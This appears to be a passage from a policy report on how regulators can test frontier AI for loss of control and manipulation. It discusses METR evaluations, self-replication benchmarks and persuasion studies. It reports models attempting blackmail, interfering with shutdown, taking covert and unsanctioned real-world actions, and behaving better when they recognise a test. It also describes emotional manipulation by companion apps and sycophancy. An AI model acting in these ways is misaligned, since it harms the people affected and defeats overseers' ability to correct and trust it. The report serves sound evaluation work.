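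Even the shorter measurements are rough. The human times are uncertain, and METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A measured horizon of 16 hours might really be 11, or even six and a half. The professionals are also new to each project, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in one of METR's main sources have public solutions, which the models have probably seen in training, although it is unclear how many of these tasks METR used.

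All of these errors make a model look more capable than it is. For a regulator who wants to rule out a danger, overestimating a model is better than underestimating it, but this doesn't help once the model is too capable for the test to measure.

A bigger limitation is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and involve no opponent who might, for example, revoke the agent's login halfway through. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out long technical work, which is only one of the abilities it would need to escape human control.

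In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar weakness when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its overall capability ranking.

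A regulator could realistically run a test like METR's, because it takes one to two weeks per model and doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. Most of the work is in writing new tasks and keeping them secret. Timing three professionals on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and a useful collection needs dozens of tasks.

### Whether a model can do AI research

The Code lists self-improvement, and creating or improving other AI without human involvement, among the sources of loss of control. If a company lets a model build its successor, people may have less time to examine each generation and may understand less about how it was built.

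In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research, to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. It also misread some subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

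METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access to the model, half the time that the Code suggests for most evaluations.

METR also drew on Anthropic's answers when assessing Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the evidence came from a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. As with Mythos 5.1, METR first drafted the published summary, and Anthropic could then edit it.

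These conclusions are probably still the best available to outsiders. But they show that once models become too capable for the tests, the evaluator has to ask the company for information, and the company knows which answers would serve its interests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examined the company's rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from internal records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October, and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

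Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other plausible assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated, subjectively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's employees felt that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

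The uncertainty is a problem for any rule with a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that METR, using figures from the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A 2% safety margin would have raised that figure above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

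### Whether a model could copy itself

A model that can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be very hard to shut down. Testing this ability on the open internet would be irresponsible, so testers break the process into smaller skills and test each in a controlled environment.

*RepliBench* (2025), by the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether AI models can replicate themselves. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files, getting the copy to run elsewhere and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models were fairly good at renting cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five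 posed a credible threat of self-replication.

The scoring gave each model ten attempts and counted a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the scores overstate how reliably a model performs in everyday use. This method is sensible for a dangerous skill, because a single escape is enough for people to lose control of a model.

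These results are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

Scores for separate skills are also difficult to combine. If self-replication takes four steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is only about 13%. But that assumes one attempt at each step, and the model will do much better if it can retry after a failure, or worse if a mistake alerts a security team. Component tests are therefore most useful as an early warning. If a model fails an essential step every time, even with good tools and many attempts, self-replication is unlikely. If it passes every test, the regulator still doesn't know whether it could complete the steps in sequence while people are trying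 to stop it.

### Simulated workplaces and goal conflicts

In a propensity test, testers put a model in a situation where following its instructions or finishing its task conflicts with what people would want. They run the same situation many times and count how often the model misbehaves.

Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from several companies. In their best-known scenario, the model manages email for a fictional company and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do this made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

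These rates are alarming, but the situation was very artificial. The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options and put the compromising information where the model would find it. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% rate therefore does not predict how often office agents blackmail people, but the results do show that the safety training of several leading companies had failed to rule out this behaviour.

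Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, used a simpler test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. A model works through a series of easy maths problems and learns that its computer will shut down before it has finished. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 interfered in seven.

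Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued that the model was confused about priorities. It had been told to solve the problems and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to that task. When the two researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the interference stopped. In later experiments, Palisade found that some newer models still sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, and that small changes in wording had large effects.

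Both sides may be right about the cause, and the practical difference is smaller than it seems. The office manager who told an agent to stop at two o'clock did not say that stopping took priority over ordering supplies, because most people would find that obvious. A model that needs that instruction is still a problem, although it is much easier to fix than a model that resists because it seeks to keep running.

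The sensitivity to wording matters more for a regulator, because a provider could truthfully report either 79% or 7% for the same model and would presumably prefer to report 7%. An inspector should ask for the rate under every wording the provider tried, including those a hurried office manager might use.

### Do contrived scenarios predict real behaviour?

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier *system cards*, the documents that companies publish about a model's tests and safeguards. Pre-release tests had therefore found these kinds of misbehaviour,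 but this did not prevent the incidents.

Tests are much worse at predicting how often misbehaviour will happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in one set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

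Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, or one in 47,000 records. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 10,000. They aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tasks and the access to the internet differed, and for the same reason neither rate can be applied to an ordinary office. A propensity score is always specific to the situation in which it was measured, so a provider that uses it in a risk estimate has to explain why the customer's situation is similar.

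Searching old records is useful because it covers far more situations than anyone could stage, but it depends on the search tool. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that included the fourth incident. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The extended search found no further incidents as severe as the four already known.

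### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Clues might include an implausible company name, emails that are all suspiciously relevant, or an unusually good opportunity to misbehave.

The easiest way to measure whether models can tell they are being tested is to ask them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real conversations in 1,000 records drawn from 61 datasets. For a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83% chance of rating the test as more test-like. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the human comparison group achieved 92%. The models in the study are now well over a year old.

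This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently when it does. Researchers can use the model's written reasoning to check whether its behaviour changes. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

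Those figures show only a correlation, since whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more likely. Schoen and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the effect of a model's awareness of being tested directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that raising this awareness reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model believing it was being tested.

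Fjordmark's F3 tried to keep its access in three of 10,000 simulated jobs, or 0.03%. If it recognised 75% of the simulations and behaved perfectly in all of those, the three attempts came from the other 2,500 jobs, and its rate in situations it considers real would be 0.12%. Fjordmark later found the same rate in its customers' logs.

A perfect result is even harder to interpret. If F3 had made no attempts in 10,000 jobs, and had recognised none of them as tests, Fjordmark could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.03%. If F3 had recognised all 10,000, Fjordmark would learn almost nothing about how F3 behaves in a real office. The score would be zero in both cases, so an inspector also needs an estimate of how many tests the model recognised. The model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for that number, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

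An alarming result is more robust than a reassuring one. If a model resists a shutdown even though it may suspect that someone is watching, there is little reason to expect it to behave better unobserved. Alarming results can still mislead, because the belief that it is being tested can evidently make a model behave worse as well as better. It may treat an obvious simulation as a game in which nothing it does can hurt anyone. In the four incidents that Anthropic first assessed, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

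Evaluation awareness has already affected an expert judgement about a released model. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that is not available before a release.

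### Analysing the people and machines around the model

Even a perfect test of a model would miss failures that arise outside the model. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss of control can occur even if the model never misbehaves.

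Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries have methods for this kind of problem. One is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping a whole system within certain limits. An accident happens when the people and machines that should enforce those limits fail, which can occur even if every component works as designed. Its procedure for finding such failures in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

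*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to systems that contain AI. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For the office agent that kept ordering supplies, the loss might be money and the hazard an agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and how those giving instructions learn what happened. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, such as a stop instruction that comes too late, and the reasons they might occur.

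| Part of the control structure | In the office | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The IT department | Its list of the agent's logins is out of date |
| Actuator | The system that revokes logins | It blocks new logins but leaves open sessions running |
| Controlled process | The agent | It puts finishing the job before the instruction to stop |
| Sensor | The activity log | It updates overnight, so nobody sees the new orders until morning |

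Only one of these four failures involves a misaligned model. An inspector could check for the other three without knowing much about AI, by asking for the list of logins, revoking one and timing how long the log takes to show the change. The analysis also suggests simple repairs, such as a log that updates every minute, which would shorten the time without control regardless of why the agent kept going.

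The method identifies ways control could fail, but it does not produce a score or estimate how likely each failure is, and an analyst may overlook an important one. Barrett and colleagues examined a fairly simple arrangement and did not fully address systems with several AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, or systems without a single controller. Their framework is also not meant to determine whether a model is misaligned or whether a company should release it. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people.

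STPA is also difficult to use under the Code in practice, because neither the provider nor the customer's IT department knows both the model and the customer's office. Fjordmark could do the analysis for its own office product and for a few typical customers. A provider would, however, have all the information it needs to assess AI research inside its own company. STPA is therefore especially well suited to internal use, where the lighter tests that the Code permits before release leave the largest gap.

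### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts to combine all this evidence into a judgement about the company's own models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report runs to 186 pages and raises its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The argument consists of eight claims, each with a verbal estimate. Five of them carry most of the weight:

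| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong abilities that they conceal? | Unlikely |
| How much harm should people expect from misalignment already known? | Low |
| Is there unknown, severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere? | Very unlikely |
| How much harm should people expect from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts? | Low |
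| If a model did have unknown misalignment of the pervasive kind, would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? | Somewhat likely |

The last answer is much less reassuring than the others. Anthropic considers it only somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned and nobody had noticed. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Part of the evidence for that claim is Anthropic's own alignment assessment, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

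In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, ran no tests for the review, and describe it as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

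That last point is the most damaging. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's process would conclude "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A reader who thought the two equally likely before seeing a conclusion of "low" should then be only 61% confident that the risk was low. Even a thorough report can be weak evidence if its authors would probably have reached the same conclusion had the risk been high.

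The reviewers' own reason for agreeing is also weaker than it was a year or two ago. METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities using 38 difficult tasks. The conclusion is still reasonable because there was other evidence of limitations, particularly models' poor judgement on open-ended work. But it may soon be out of date, because each new generation of models could overcome the limitation it depends on.

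Readers cannot check all of METR's review because Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the underlying report. The reviewers saw these examples in the internal version, and they led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't tell how serious the examples are or whether METR interpreted them correctly. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and says that none affected its conclusions.

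Redaction affected METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic even more. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. This concern is legitimate, and publishing methods for accelerating AI research could also increase the risk. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged.

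The three reviewers took on the work before Anthropic announced better access for outside evaluators, and they did not have that access. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff members company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, but the arrangement is still voluntary and covers only one company.

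A regulator could carry out a review like METR's with a few capable people and a provider's full report. The reviewers could establish which claims support the conclusion, whether the evidence for each is strong enough, and what would have to go wrong for the conclusion to fail. To check that the test results are accurate and that the report includes every relevant incident, they would also need the underlying records, starting with the examples that Anthropic left out of its public report.

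## Measuring how far AI models can manipulate people

Testers can check a log to see whether a model can keep its access to an office's computers. Manipulation is harder to test because the result is a change in a person. People start with different opinions, change their minds for many reasons, and often can't say why they did.

Persuasion is also not harmful in itself. A chatbot that talks someone into quitting smoking might get the same persuasion score as one that talks them into a fake investment. A high score could therefore be a warning sign, or it could mean that the model explains things well.

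Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the AI Act's ban on manipulation depends on significant harm. The most direct test would therefore be to let a model try to seriously harm someone, but no ethics committee would approve that. The researchers' experiments at Google DeepMind measured milder outcomes because causing real harm would be indefensible. Any ethical experiment will likewise measure less serious outcomes than the harm on which the ban depends.

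### Persuasion experiments with people

In most studies, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI model instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation.

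The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 12 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9. An earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, so a provider that tests only such messages will underestimate how persuasive its model is.

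The study was large enough to separate the things that might make a model more persuasive:

| What the researchers changed | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
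| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The last row shows that no personalisation method the researchers tried added more than one point. This is surprising, because much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to the individual, which the Code's definition of harmful manipulation specifically mentions.

A smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), initially seemed to show a bigger effect. It had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal data about the participants. In debates where AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data did better 64% of the time. The study also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that second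 claim in an *Author Correction* in September 2026 because they had found a calculation error. The best estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds of higher agreement, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than double.

The two studies are compatible, and together they indicate that personal data probably helps a little. But the models in the larger study had only a short questionnaire. A companion app that has talked to someone every night for five months has much more information about them, and a regulator can't tell from these results how useful that information would be.

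Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small model can be this persuasive, a provider could argue that persuasion isn't a systemic risk under the Act.

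There is some evidence against that argument. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI in which more capable models shifted people's opinions more. Hackenburg's team also found that larger models were more persuasive when all the models had the same further training, but not reliably so among the companies' finished products. The provider's argument is hard to settle in general, but evaluators can test it for a particular model by including an older model and a small one in the same experiment.

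Even a regulator could afford this. Suppose it wants to know whether a new model is two points more persuasive than last year's. If people's second answers vary by about 20 points (one standard deviation) after adjusting for their first answers, testing each model on 1,600 people would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying 3,200 people £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £12,800, plus staff and platform fees.

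### AI against expert persuaders

A score of 12 points is easier to interpret alongside a human score. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6, even though the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

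The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. This suggests a provider could test a simple safeguard, such as limiting the length and speed of replies in political conversations.

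The result of comparing AI with human persuaders depends on which humans are chosen. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found AI more persuasive than people (0.203 scale points versus 0.135). But the people appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, so they couldn't answer viewers' objections. A provider could therefore make the comparison alarming or reassuring through its choice of human persuaders.

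Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

For a regulator, accuracy may be the most useful thing these experiments measure, because false claims are much closer to distortion than a change of opinion is. Accuracy is also practical to measure. The 2025 study used AI models and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 claims. Providers could report the share of false claims next to every persuasion score. Without that figure, two models that each shift opinions by 10 points would look equally worrying, even if one made three times as many false claims.

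### How long the effects last and whether people act on them

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the expert comparison were contacted again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

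A single conversation therefore has little long-term effect on someone's opinion. That is reassuring about a chatbot someone uses once, but less so about one they talk to daily, since each conversation could renew the effect. Testing whether this happens would require an experiment lasting months.

Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

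The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not get the most petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the true correlation could easily be 0.5, so this evidence is weak. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

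A provider that measures only changes in opinion could therefore miss that a model is very good at getting people to act on views they already hold. In a referendum, getting supporters to vote may matter as much as persuading opponents.

The result for donations was similar to that for petitions. In the experts study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

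Everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. A real campaign has to get people to start talking to a chatbot and keep talking for ten minutes, which may well be harder than persuading them during the conversation.

### Separating manipulation from persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation specifically, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two nutritional supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody could lose their savings or take something harmful.

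One group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one option using manipulative techniques. A second group talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but it was told not to deceive anyone and was not told to use those techniques. A third group read one-sided information on cards. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition, put part of their bonus into the fund or give up some of it for a trial of the supplement. They believed these choices were real until the researchers explained the experiment at the end.

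The study measures *propensity*, which is how often the model uses any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or a false sense of urgency. It also measures *efficacy*, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. But the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. It clearly affected only a few outcomes, such as how many people switched to the other supplement.

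Some techniques may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded in those where it disparaged another group. These are only correlations, though, and they were not corrected for the number of comparisons made. The model might also have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

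Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because someone may have changed their mind over a good argument in the same conversation rather than manipulation. Comparing the AI groups with the cards therefore mostly shows that conversation persuades people better than cards do. Comparing the two AI groups is a better test of what manipulation adds, and on this evidence it usually adds little. Manipulation could still do harm, since a technique that fails on most people might work on someone in debt or in despair.

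The results also varied a lot by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Its safety training may explain the weaker effect on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful. Results for people in India differed from those for people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. This variation is a problem for European regulators because much of the evidence on persuasion, including all three studies led by Hackenburg, comes from British participants. The experiments on voters by Lin and colleagues, which Akbulut's team cites, did include Poland. A provider that relies on British results should at least repeat part of the experiment in a few EU countries and languages.

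A regulator could realistically copy Google DeepMind's method, since the team has published its test materials. Propensity is easier to measure than efficacy because an inspector needs only transcripts and a consistent way of marking them, while measuring efficacy requires new participants for each topic and country.

### Automated tests and simulated users

Automated tests avoid the cost of participants altogether. Akbulut and colleagues review several:

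- PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks.
- DarkBench looks for manipulative design, including flattery and attempts to keep users talking.
- MACHIAVELLI measures deception, manipulation and power-seeking.
- OpenDeception has AI models play both sides of a conversation and looks for deceptive behaviour.

An inspector could run tests like these overnight and repeat them after every update. They suit rules about conduct, such as a possible ban on emotional pressure when a user tries to leave, because the forbidden behaviour appears in the text the model produces. They can't measure whether that behaviour would work on anyone.

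Another AI model usually has to grade the answers, and somebody has to check its grades. Akbulut's team compared their grader's judgements with 5,401 human ones, but only for conversations about public policy, so they reported the propensity to manipulate for that subject alone. A provider that used the same grader for companion chatbots would have to validate it again on those conversations.

Some researchers go further and use an AI model to play the person whom another model is trying to persuade. If that worked, a provider could run a million persuasion experiments without recruiting anybody. So far the simulated people aren't very lifelike. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that every model tested failed to reproduce participants' initial opinions. The overall changes in the simulated opinions matched people's, within statistical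 error, only when the researchers supplied realistic starting opinions. Even then, the simulated opinions changed more often and in smaller steps than people's did, and the models could not predict which comments people would find most convincing.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated person whose beliefs follow explicit rules of probability and change with each message. The simulation scored 81 on a measure of human-likeness, compared with 64 for ordinary simulations and 80 for a human reference. This is promising, but a simulation that behaves like the average participant may still be wrong about how unusual participants respond, and they matter most for serious harm.

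Simulated users can also change how the persuading model behaves. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones. In other tests, a model might use them less often with simulated people, particularly if it detects that it is being tested.

For now, simulated users are useful for finding bad behaviour in a model, but not for estimating how much that behaviour would affect people. If a simulated user provokes a model into making a threat, the threat is real evidence about the model. But if 12% of simulated voters change sides, that is very weak evidence of how real voters would respond.

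### Companion chatbots and conversation logs

None of these persuasion experiments covers a case like that of the divorced man whose companion app kept him up at night. He talked to the chatbot for months, and nobody was trying to change his opinion. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects they did not test.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025) came much closer in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They held short conversations on six popular companion apps, using an AI model to write the user's side, and then said goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, roughly four in ten replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In separate experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Much of the increase came from curiosity and anger rather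 than enjoyment.

An inspector could repeat the first part within days. The experiments show that the tactic keeps people online for a few more minutes. That effect on behaviour matters for consumer law, but it is much smaller than five months of lost sleep.

In longer studies, it can also be hard to tell what the chatbot caused. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may also use it more. The researchers could not tell how much of this the chatbot had caused, because they had randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but not to different amounts of use.

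*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, is easier to study. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering model more highly. Users' ratings are therefore a bad safety measure here, and training a model on them may make it more sycophantic.

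In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this before release.

Conversation logs cover situations that no laboratory could stage, including people in crisis, relationships that last for months, and decisions with real consequences. They also reveal rare problems. Sharma and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An experiment with 500 conversations would probably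 miss a problem that rare, but at 10 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 5,000 would mean 2,000 cases.

But a log only covers what happened in the chat. The companion app's records would show the divorced man leaving the chat at half past one in the morning, but not how he slept or whether he had stopped seeing his friends. They also wouldn't show how he would have fared without the app. The best evidence would come from adding a survey about sleep and friendships to the randomised comparisons that app developers already run.

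### From percentage points to people

Persuasion experiments measure the average shift in people's views, but estimating risk requires knowing how many people would be affected. An example is the campaign group that plans three million private conversations before a referendum.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an immediate shift of 12.9 points among the people they later contacted again. The share of people who changed sides could be different, since everyone might have moved a little without anybody crossing the midpoint. To count those who switched, the provider must assume where people started. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved up by 12.9 points, those who began between 37.1 and 50 would cross the midpoint. They make up 12.9% of the total, or 387,000 people in three million conversations.

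That figure applies only if everyone the campaign contacts has a full conversation. If only 5% do, there are 150,000 conversations. The effect also fades, and the table uses the 2025 study's result for one month and the 2026 study's result for ten months.

| People who have switched sides | Immediately | After one month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
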